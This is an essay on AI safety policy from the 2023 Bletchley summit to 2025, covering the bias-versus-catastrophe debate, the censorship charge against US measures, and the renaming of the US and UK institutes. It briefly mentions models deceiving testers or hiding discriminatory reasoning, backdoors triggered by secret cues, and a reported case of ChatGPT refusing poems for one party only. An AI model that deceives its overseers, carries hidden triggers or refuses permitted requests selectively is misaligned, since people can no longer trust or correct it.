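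UKTN's guest article *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) defended the agenda, arguing that when people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warn of danger, others should take them at their word. This argument from authority would persuade few of the open letter's signatories, since Altman's company was among those they accused of shaping the rules. Britain's national academies took a middle position in the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, asking for systems to address both the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk.

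### Is it the same kind of work?

The dispute over invitations reflected a broader disagreement about whether bias, deceptive content and catastrophic risks belong under one heading. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) later made a more careful case for a single heading. It defends almost the same definition as the British government's, that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers accept this in principle but in practice reserve the term for work on catastrophes caused by future systems. They argue that this matters because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding and whom politicians consult. They think governments should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

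They also supply good evidence that the methods for reducing the two kinds of harm overlap. Developers can filter both hateful text and dangerous technical information out of training data. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, could also help with both. A model might give acceptable reasons for rejecting job applicants when it has in fact worked out their race from their addresses, and another might deceive its testers. The models' answers may not reveal either problem, so someone has to examine the calculations.

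Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found more common ground in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compared about 1,800 papers on AI safety with about as many on AI ethics. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers dealt more with anticipating what capable systems might do.

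These overlaps are a reason to share tools and perhaps staff, but a weaker reason to put the results in one report. A weapons test still needs a biologist with access to classified information, and a bias test needs a statistician and probably a lawyer. After the summit, one of the academics in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* listed disinformation, bias in public services, cyberattacks and biochemical weapons, and said "they all require different solutions".

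Britain's Equality Act 2010 already forbids employers and service providers to discriminate by race or sex, whether or not they use software, so the enforcement that CDT and the other signatories wanted could begin at once for that kind of harm. No comparable body of law set out how developers should test whether a new model could help with weapons. This legal difference is the best argument for the British division of labour, but it holds only if the other forums do their share, and Edwards objected to the white paper on the grounds that they might not.

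A broad definition of safety is compatible with separate tests. The philosophers' proposal concerns the boundaries of a research field, and a government could accept it and still have separate teams test for weapons risks and discrimination. The British introduction took a similar approach, defining safety broadly but choosing two risks for one meeting. The commitments are harder to defend in this way because they put bias and self-replication in one list of things to test.

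### Attention, money and staff

The people who signed the open letter wanted present harms on the agenda mainly because those harms were already real. *Whose Safety?* (2026) supports their case with the finding that none of 2,182 papers on AI safety named Black communities. Researchers had documented racial harms in health, hiring and speech recognition, but mostly classified them as bias and published the work as ethics. The study concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake" rather than on severity.

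Its figures fit at least as well with the explanation that technical researchers wrote about models and left out victims of every kind. Most abstracts described what a model does, such as producing a bad output or being jailbroken, and 37% named no harm at all. Only 28 of the papers, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk, even though the field is famous for it. Research on jailbreaks may also help prevent catastrophes without mentioning them, so 1.3% probably understates the relevant work.

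Real and serious harms warrant action whether or not they are classed as safety issues. American law treats lending discrimination as a civil rights violation, and victims would gain little if officials renamed it a safety failure. They might lose something, since a civil rights claim can lead to compensation, while the British institute's evaluations could only produce a report.

Campaigners also worried that talk of extinction draws attention away from people who are suffering now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that proponents of this claim have to show that such talk increases hype and investment, or gives technology executives more influence, and that these effects reduce action on present harms. The paper finds these causal steps doubtful and adds that regulating current harms might also lower existential risk.

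*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi showed people stories about existential risk from AI. The participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The review notes that the experiment measured individuals' concerns, not the effects on budgets or regulators' agendas. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a summit with two days and about 150 seats has limited time for each.

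The argument for two headings is based on the same scarcity. If an institute has a dozen people who can test for biological weapons risks, its managers have less time for work on pathogens when they also have to arrange audits of stereotypes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems but concede that merging the two communities might not be desirable, because separate groups can follow their own lines of inquiry without a "forced synthesis" diluting them.

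*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues the opposite, that regulators will have to deal with both short-term and long-term risks anyway and that handling them together avoids inefficient specialisation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found such specialisation in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, where more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The study cannot show whether this is inefficient, because people with very different expertise, such as biologists and employment lawyers, do not often write papers together.

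The record of US AISI suggests that both sides overestimated the effect of grouping bias with catastrophic risk. The institute's broad mandate does not seem to have diverted its published tests from biology and cyberattacks, and it had no visible benefit for victims of discrimination.

### Allies and enemies

Grouping bias with catastrophic risk can also help gather support. Unions, civil rights groups and people worried about biological weapons have more influence together than separately, and a minister who wants money for testing can draw on all of them. Harris was, in effect, offering the campaigners outside Bletchley Park a place in the AI safety coalition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience signed alongside the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, showing that such alliances were possible.

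They may also be shallow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalised coexistence", in which each camp states its priorities at the same conference and avoids the hard questions. This helps the camps form broad coalitions and show regulators a united front. But it also lets one side mention the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods, which fairly describes what happened to algorithmic discrimination at US AISI.

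Cooperation between the two fields was rare in their data. They had an AI model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and 95.4% hardly did either. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 showed coexistence, 59 seriously tried to bridge the fields and 32 mainly attacked the other side. Politicians who grouped the harms together were assuming cooperation that barely existed among the experts.

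A broad coalition also takes on its members' opponents. Testing whether a model can help someone make nerve agents is among the least controversial parts of AI policy, and a witness whom Republicans had invited to Congress praised that part of Biden's order. Deciding what counts as misinformation divides people by party. If one institute does both, a legislator who objects to the second task can cut the budget that pays for the first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, without testing it, that staying out of the conflict between safety and ethics can "protect institutional funding from political polarization".

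They also reply that camps that refuse to deal with each other tend to believe caricatures of each other, which can harden the polarisation a cautious official hopes to avoid. A narrow programme can still attract opposition for reasons unrelated to bias or speech. The interim list for Executive Order 14110's reporting duty left out bias, but the duty drew protests over the use of the Defense Production Act.

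## How the censorship charge was built from these texts

The charge that "AI safety" is a way of controlling speech is older than the voluntary commitments and the order. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made it on 6 June 2023, more than six weeks before the first companies signed. By the end of 2024, Republican staff in the House of Representatives had based a new version of it on the NIST framework, the commitments and the order.

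### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He went through common fears about AI one at a time, and treated the fear that AI would kill everyone separately from the fear that it would ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He called the first fear a "category error" and described the movement behind it as a cult. He made the censorship charge in answer to the second.

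He even gave the two groups different names. In his account, people worried about extinction had used the term "AI safety", and people worried about social harms later introduced "AI alignment", which annoyed the first group. This history is doubtful, because researchers concerned about catastrophe had long used "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its builders intend. But he did distinguish the two kinds of harm, whereas in July the White House put bias and self-replication in the same list of things to test.

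Andreessen, a director of Facebook's parent company, based his argument on social media. He wrote that governments and activists had spent years pressing platforms to suppress more content, and that they were now bringing the same concerns to AI. He called algorithmic bias the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. His argument depends on this comparison, which treats an unfair decision as a kind of expression and so makes correcting it look like censorship. But a lender does not suppress speech when it fixes a model that overcharges graduates of historically Black colleges.

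Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, pointed out that Andreessen's essay contained no specific case of AI censorship going too far. Andreessen could have cited OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT refuse requests for hateful, violent or adult material, or Elon Musk's objection to companies "training A.I. to be woke". But the companies had made these choices themselves, before any White House pledge.

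Andreessen (2023) returned to the subject in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October, two weeks before Biden signed the order. Under the heading "The Enemy" he described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". Further down he added "speech control and thought control". He was now merging the groups he had separated in June. He probably didn't take the idea from the White House, because he didn't mention the commitments and his list also covers environmentalism and corporate social responsibility.

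Fortune (2023) reported the attack on trust and safety as part of a broader attack on tech sceptics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called the passage a "literal enemies list" and argued that it spoiled a strong case about the harm of slowing innovation.

Others were already making a related charge in Congress before the executive order was issued. On 14 September 2023, two days after the second group of companies signed the commitments, the journalist Michael Shellenberger testified to a Senate committee about AI and what he called the "Censorship Industrial Complex" of government agencies and contractors. Shellenberger (2023) argued that many of the government-funded people raising alarm about deepfakes also wanted more control over social media.

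### Do limits on speech always grow?

In the June essay Andreessen wrote that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every service that carries or generates speech has to restrict some of it, such as sexual images of children and incitement to violence.
2. To do so it needs a framework, meaning rules and people who enforce them.
3. Once a framework exists, government agencies and pressure groups demand that it cover more and more speech, as they did on social media.
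4. The same people are now building a framework for AI, with the same concerns about hate speech and misinformation.
5. Therefore the limits on what AI may say will keep expanding, and will eventually cover ordinary political disagreement.

He thought the stakes were higher than on social media because AI would become "the control layer for everything in the world".

Few people would dispute the first two premises, and the third has some evidence behind it. The Senate Commerce Committee cited the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created with broad bipartisan support to protect national security. In its report, the committee said that the Biden administration had turned CISA into an "unaccountable censorship agency" and that legislators considering creating AI agencies should remember the example.

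One of the better-documented cases predates that administration. In November 2020, while Trump was still president, a private election consortium sent CISA an inaccurate tip about a *New York Times* reporter's post on delays in counting votes in Green Bay, Wisconsin. According to Fang's *Testimony to Congress on the Threat of Online Censorship* (2024), CISA passed the tip to Twitter without checking it, and Twitter made the post nearly invisible. An agency that protected voting systems had moved on to judging what a journalist wrote about an election. This is the kind of expansion Andreessen described, and it happened under a Republican president.

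"Inevitability" is too strong. Gordon noted that Andreessen praised Twitter and Substack as exceptions, and Twitter had loosened its rules after Musk bought it. The AI documents don't show a steady expansion either. NIST's voluntary profile of July 2024 went further than the commitments by suggesting filters for "false" content. But the White House dropped bias when it turned the red-teaming pledge into a mandatory reporting list, and US AISI left bias out of its guidance on misuse. Officials wrote more narrowly when companies had to comply than when they could ignore the text, which is close to the opposite of what the argument predicts.

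The first premise also has a problem. If any framework leads to political censorship, then so does the one for images of child abuse, which Andreessen accepted. The argument is therefore only a reason to care where the limits stop and how hard they are to extend, not a reason to reject all limits. A rule about nerve agents is harder to extend than a rule about harmful content.

### The hearing of February 2024

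The House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government held a hearing on AI and censorship on 6 February 2024. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired it, opened by accusing the government of "weaponizing artificial intelligence tools to limit speech in real time and at scale", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024).

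That is a different accusation from Andreessen's. The hearing was mostly about officials using AI to censor people by finding and removing their posts. The commitments and the order are relevant mainly to officials controlling an AI's own output by getting a company to change what its chatbot will say.

Much of the evidence concerned research grants. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter for the Daily Caller News Foundation, testified that in September 2021 the National Science Foundation had given $750,000 each to 12 teams working on misinformation, and six of them later received another $5 million. Jordan quoted a University of Michigan pitch that promised to help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". But these awards came almost two years before the commitments, and they paid for tools that sort social media posts.

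Lee Fang, an independent journalist, spoke about private firms as well as government. He described how Moderna used an AI company to monitor talk about vaccines across 150 million websites, and how bots reported pro-Palestinian posts in bulk so platforms would remove them. He didn't discuss the commitments or the order. He was more careful than some of his questioners. When Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed him to agree that the science foundation's grants amounted to censorship, Fang said they would be censorship if there was evidence that anyone had used them that way.

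Greg Lukianoff, the head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, came closest to the charge as it later developed. Lukianoff (2024), in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, warned that a regulatory panic could let a few people decide which ideas and questions everyone else may explore "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment.'" His main worry was that heavy regulation would favour a handful of existing companies, whose staff tend to share political views, and that with few competitors, their models' biases could come to be treated as something like official fact. This account is more plausible than Jordan's because it doesn't require anyone to intend censorship.

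Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked Lukianoff about the order, which Massie said was "trying to ban AI". Lukianoff didn't agree, and told the House Judiciary Committee that parts of the order were good, but that it "takes for granted" that hate speech should be regulated. The order does not contain the phrase "hate speech". Its closest wording is the item on "inflammatory" outputs, which concerns federal agencies' own chatbots. Lukianoff may have meant the "discriminatory outputs" in the definition of red-teaming. If so, he had a point, because the White House never explained whether they included offensive text.

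Lukianoff also said that FIRE had asked ChatGPT to write a poem on why each member of the subcommittee was the best politician in the country, and that it refused only for Republicans, including Jordan. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, then entered into the record poems in which ChatGPT praised Jordan and several of his Republican colleagues. Lukianoff answered that the results varied between attempts but consistently favoured one side, and that he had screenshots. Even if he was right, the test showed a fault in OpenAI's product and provided no evidence that an official had asked for it. The same is true of the far better-known trouble with Google's Gemini image generator later that month.

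Democrats spent most of their time on what Trump might do in a second term. The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of "Weaponized" Government* observed that each party feared the other's use of the technology, and credited Lukianoff with cutting through the partisanship. Dan Goldman of New York did address the main accusation, saying that the committee had interviewed more than 30 witnesses in private and that every one had denied that the government coerced, pressured or threatened a social media company.

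The Democrats' witness, Norman Eisen, a former White House ethics lawyer and ambassador under Barack Obama, replied that officials may make their views on "safety or other concerns" known to AI companies without violating the First Amendment. That depends on how they do it, and the Supreme Court took up the question twice in the next five months.

### When a request becomes a threat

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so OpenAI may train its chatbot to refuse to discuss elections. Officials may also express their own views, so a president can call a chatbot's answers disgraceful and ask its maker to improve them. But officials may not threaten a company to make it suppress speech. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure "jawboning".

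The leading case for many years was *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices naming titles it found objectionable for young readers, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court looked at what the commission did in practice and found an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

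In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided on 30 May 2024, the court applied that rule to insurance. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's of London she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, was coercion aimed at the association's advocacy. They considered four questions that lower courts had used, none of which settles a case alone. The table applies these questions to both the Vullo case and the commitments.

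| Question | The allegations against Vullo | The voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| How did the official put the request? | In a private meeting, followed by letters to the industry | In a public announcement with a published text |
| Could the official punish a refusal? | Yes, she could investigate and fine insurers | Not directly, though the White House was preparing an executive order |
| Did the recipient treat it as a threat? | Lloyd's agreed to drop gun-related business | Seven companies joined publicly, and Microsoft favoured stricter rules |
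| Did the official mention consequences? | Yes, leniency for those who cooperated | None in the text |

The commitments look mild beside the insurance case, and they lack its other element, a speaker or viewpoint that the official wanted to suppress. But the table compares allegations about a private conversation with a public document, and readers can't learn from the published text what officials may have said to companies in private.

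*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided on 26 June 2024, was about such conversations. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about Covid-19 and elections. An appeals court had found that several agencies had probably coerced the platforms or encouraged them too strongly. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had to show that a particular official's pressure led a particular platform to restrict their own posts, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had begun doing so before much of the contact.

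People on both sides have overstated this decision. The court did not rule on whether the White House had behaved lawfully or used coercion.

Tracing cause and effect would be harder with AI. A user whose post disappears can at least point to the post and the date. A developer changes a model's behaviour by training it on many examples, for many reasons, and a person who gets a bland answer has no way to learn why. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, made a similar point at the hearing, saying that people don't get to see what an algorithm has filtered out. The company would know and could sue, but if it depends on government goodwill, it has reasons to keep quiet.

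In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to Jordan that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company in 2021 over social media posts about Covid-19, including humour and satire. This is hard to reconcile with what Goldman had said about the witnesses. Zuckerberg added that the decisions to take posts down had been Meta's own, so his letter is better evidence that officials pressured the company than that they gave it orders.

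### From the party platform to the House report

By then the charge was official Republican policy. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In its July 2024 platform, the party promised to repeal the order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The platform did not identify a clause of the order that did this.

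The House report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, tried to supply the missing detail. Staff of the Judiciary Committee and its weaponization subcommittee issued it on 18 December 2024. It moved the argument from government-funded tools for policing social media to government influence over AI models.

The staff first put the federal frameworks, the voluntary commitments and the order in one timeline, as stages of a single effort. The White House had encouraged this reading in September 2023, when it called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and announced in the same fact sheet that it was developing an executive order. But a timeline gives each entry the same weight, and only the order's reporting duty directly bound AI developers. Congress had also asked for the NIST framework before Biden took office.

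Next, the staff argued that the voluntary measures were coercive, relying on earlier work about social media. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) described a months-long campaign in which White House officials pressed Facebook, Google and Amazon over posts, videos and books. The committee said Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in response by the end of 2021.

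The parallel is somewhat persuasive. Three of the first seven companies to sign the commitments, Amazon, Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, had already experienced this White House's displeasure. It asked for the commitments while saying it was moving "urgently on regulatory action", so a sensible executive would have seen an advantage in agreeing.

Companies may well have felt pressure to sign, but what happened afterwards doesn't look much like coercion. There is little sign that they felt much pressure to keep their promises. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the signatories had promised, and no company is known to have suffered as a result.

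In the third step, the staff objected that "harmful bias" and "misinformation" are so vague that officials could stretch them to cover opinions they dislike. This is the best part of their report. The White House left "harmful bias" undefined in the commitments, and NIST's definition of misinformation in the generative AI profile was loose enough to include satire. Vague terms are especially dangerous in rules about speech, because people who can't tell what is prohibited will also avoid saying things that are allowed.

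The objection is stronger against some documents than others. "Misinformation" appears in neither the commitments nor the order. "Algorithmic discrimination" also has a fairly definite meaning, because Biden's racial equity order had tied it to legally protected traits. Conservatives often dispute which differences in treatment are unjustified, but that dispute is about civil rights law.

The staff also took the phrase "algorithmic discrimination" from the July 2023 fact sheet and treated it as part of the companies' commitments. In the copy kept by AGORA, the phrase appears in a closing list of the administration's other work, where it describes the racial equity order, an instruction to federal agencies. The companies pledged to prioritise research on avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". The subjects overlap, but the staff's reading presents a duty of federal agencies as a promise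 by private companies.

### Three sections in one sentence

The staff similarly joined three sections of the order in one sentence: section 4.1(a), which asked NIST for voluntary guidelines; section 4.2(a), which contained the reporting duty; and section 7.1(a), which told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws against discrimination involving AI.

The order contains no scheme in which the government writes standards against discrimination, companies test their models against those standards, and the results go to Washington before release. Section 7.1(a) had no connection with the company reports. But someone who reads about all three in one sentence can easily combine them into such a scheme.

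The staff's worry was fair in November 2023, because bias results could have entered the reports through NIST's red-teaming guidance. But by the time they published their reading in December 2024, the draft of that guidance, which excluded bias, had been public for almost five months, making the worry much weaker.

Critics concluded from all this that testing before release would let the government demand censorship. That is false if it means that the order gave officials a legal power to demand changes, because the order only required companies to report. But it is reasonable to think that regular contact before release would make an informal demand easier. US AISI had early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, so an official who wanted to complain about a model's politics would have known whom to call. If the company then changed the model before release,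 the public would never have seen the original answers.

The published record contains no evidence that this happened, and the two evaluations the institute published under Biden did not test for political content.

### Ordering censorship and making it easier

Critics have often moved between two claims that need different evidence. The stronger claim is that the government ordered AI companies to censor. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, came close to making it in an opinion article, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, where she cited both of the subcommittee's AI reports and wrote that Americans were paying for "a powerful AI censorship regime". Proving that claim would require a binding rule against lawful expression, or a threat of the kind the association alleged against Vullo, and the commitments and the order contain neither.

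The texts support the weaker claim that they created some pressure and a channel through which officials could apply more. Companies expected regulation, some wanted federal contracts, and the budget office advised agencies to ask suppliers for the results of tests for "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs. A cautious company might have made its chatbot blander without any official asking it to. Nobody has measured how much this happened, and companies had commercial reasons to avoid offensive chatbots anyway.

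Eisen's reply answers the strong claim better than the weak one. He was right that officials may tell AI companies what worries them. He also told the House Judiciary Committee that AI, like the trains of the 1940s, is a technology people can use well or badly. But he didn't explain how outsiders would know when advice had become a threat. On the third day of the Biden administration, a White House official had emailed Twitter to ask about removing a post by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. "ASAP". When Jordan asked for a yes or no on whether this was appropriate, Eisen replied that news reports had found the post's suggestion about a vaccine death to be false. Plaskett noted that asking Twitter to start the process didn't mean the post would come down. Neither quite answered the question, since most false statements are lawful speech.

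Civil rights groups have responded that discrimination is something systems do to people. In July 2025, after Trump signed an order against "woke AI", Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference told the Associated Press that there was no such thing. She distinguished instead between technology that discriminates and technology that works for everyone. This is a good answer for hiring software and loan models, because a rejected applicant has missed out on a job or a loan regardless of anyone's politics. It is less helpful for a chatbot's paragraph on immigration, because people disagree about which answer would work for everyone.

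Views within the House differed. On 17 December 2024, the day before the censorship report, a task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published a 253-page report on AI policy with 89 recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collects fifteen responses to it, including one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

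The two claims also call for different remedies. If the government had ordered censorship, the obvious response would be to repeal the order and let the injured parties sue. Repeal would do less if the government had only opened a channel to the companies, because officials can call them without an executive order. The Senate Commerce Committee recommended legislation to make federal agencies' communications with private companies more transparent, and Fang also asked for better disclosure. A public log of what officials asked AI developers to change would let outsiders check the weaker claim, whichever party held the White House.

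## How both governments separated the harms from 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This cancelled Biden's instructions but left in place much of what agencies had already written, including NIST's guidance and the budget office's rules. Over the next two years, the American and British governments both kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but ended the work on bias at the institutes that ran the tests. The US government then wrote new rules about political bias, which Biden's order had not mentioned.

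### The review of Biden's measures

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required his advisers on science, national security and AI to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to conflict with or hinder the new policy, or propose doing so. The advisers also had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

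Trump's stated reason was that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he did not identify any part of Biden's order that had produced such bias. The phrase appears in his order's opening statement of purpose but not in its instructions, much like "disinformation" in Biden's order. The test for the review was the policy in section 2, which is to sustain American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Reviewers could easily have kept a guide on biological weapons under this test, since it serves national security, but they had no clear rule for a guide on biased loan models.

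The budget office had 60 days to revise M-24-10, its memo on how agencies use AI, and a companion memo on how they buy it. It released both revisions in April. Officials quoted by the White House (2025) gave practical reasons for the changes. Lynne Parker of the president's science office talked about removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed outdated purchasing rules for slow adoption.

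In the new memorandum on use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), budget director Russell Vought put rights and safety back together. Biden's budget office had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. Vought replaced them with one, "high-impact AI", which covers significant effects on either. An agency using such a system, for example to screen benefit claims, kept most of its paperwork. It still had to test the system and consider its effects on civil rights, but it no longer had a separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

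### Britain's institute becomes a security institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

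Kyle's mention of free speech is puzzling, because the institute's founding plan did not list it as a subject. The plan did list manipulation and large-scale disinformation campaigns, and he may have meant these. If so, he was describing that work as its critics did.

Fraud and images of child abuse are not catastrophic risks in the usual sense. Kyle was mostly separating crimes and attacks, whatever their size, from other harms. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights.

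The future of work on loss of control was less clear at first. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute no longer appeared to be concentrating on AI "running amok". Kyle's letter suggests otherwise. In its closing paragraphs, he cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that Britain must not ignore this possibility.

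Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus "from the start has been on security". This is only partly true. The evaluations it published with its American counterpart in late 2024 measured neither bias nor misinformation. But Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would examine both, and Meyer noted that the institute had invited grant applications on such topics, including the effects of biased AI in transport and emergency services.

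Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. This is hard to reconcile with his department's announcement on bias unless the institute had already been doing little about bias.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with them. In his letter, Kyle cited two efforts to address them: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition for ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and his department's work on AI assurance,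 meaning methods of checking that systems are trustworthy.

Neither is quite a replacement. A competition can pay for a better audit of hiring software, but it does not give anyone early access to a new frontier model to test how it treats different groups. The institute could have asked for that access. Britain's Equality Act still applied, though, and the institute had never had the power to enforce it.

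AI Now, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, had a different complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was worried about the security work itself. Companies were starting to sell frontier models for military use, and such models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, including leaks of sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear the systems too early. She wanted evaluators kept well apart from industry partnerships. When the government announced the institute's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tested.

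The institute continued to study some social questions. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published three experiments by the institute's researchers and academic colleagues on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people talked with chatbots about political issues. Persuasion had been on the institute's list in 2023, and a government concerned about foreign propaganda can easily call it a security matter.

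### The American institute loses "safety"

In March 2025 NIST changed the agreement that outside researchers sign to work with US AISI. WIRED reported the changes in an article reprinted in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It also removed work on authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material. Instead, it asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

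NIST thus deleted both the name catastrophe researchers use for their field and the name discrimination researchers use for theirs. Removing the work on provenance is the hardest change to explain as a defence of free speech, because labelling a video as machine-made does not stop anyone from publishing it.

The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' outputs. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, objected to treating this work as politics. The objection is sound for many of the older examples, since auditors with any view of feminism can count how often a hiring tool marks down women. NIST's new priority requires measurement at least as much, because researchers first have to decide what a politically neutral answer looks like.

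On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of years of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

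The quotation fits the institute's record badly. The institute's guidance was voluntary, so it had not limited anyone. If the complaint was about censorship disguised as national security, it didn't match the institute's security work, which was largely biological and cyber testing. Lutnick kept that testing, and his department told the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would seek voluntary agreements with developers, as before, and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

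The Commerce Department also gave the centre duties that were more nationalistic. It would compare American and foreign systems, look for "backdoors" in adversaries' models (hidden instructions that make a model misbehave on a secret cue), and resist what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation. The new list omits bias, discrimination and watermarking, which were all in the institute's founding brief. It also omits loss of control, unless the reference to covert malicious behaviour in foreign systems counts. Kyle had said which programmes would deal with bias, but Lutnick named no other office to take it over.

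Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie described a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie's account is more accurate about what the centre tests, but Carvao's fits the rest of the list better.

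### Deletions and additions in the Action Plan

The White House published its AI action plan on 23 July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains the administration's most specific deletion, an instruction for NIST to remove every mention of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction appears under a heading about protecting free speech and American values.

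Only some of this was in the 2023 framework. Misinformation and carbon emissions are mainly subjects of the 2024 profile for generative AI, where NIST had linked both to the characteristic "safe". The White House did not tell NIST to remove harmful bias, one of the framework's main subjects, or to stop calling fairness a characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST could have followed the instructions literally and kept most of its advice on discrimination.

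Built In's *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Is Here, And It's About What You'd Expect* called the instruction paradoxical in a plan that promotes free speech. The White House can fairly reply that NIST is part of the government, which may edit its own advice without censoring anybody. But deleting the word "misinformation" does not address the problem it described. One example NIST cited, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, moved the stock market. Limiting the definition to fabricated evidence of that sort would have met the objection that the old one covered satire.

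The White House also took this narrower approach to deceptive content elsewhere in the plan. It asked NIST to consider turning a programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline, so that courts could recognise fabricated evidence, and it cited the Take It Down Act, a law against sexual images published without consent. Both measures address a specific harm and do not require officials to rule on political claims.

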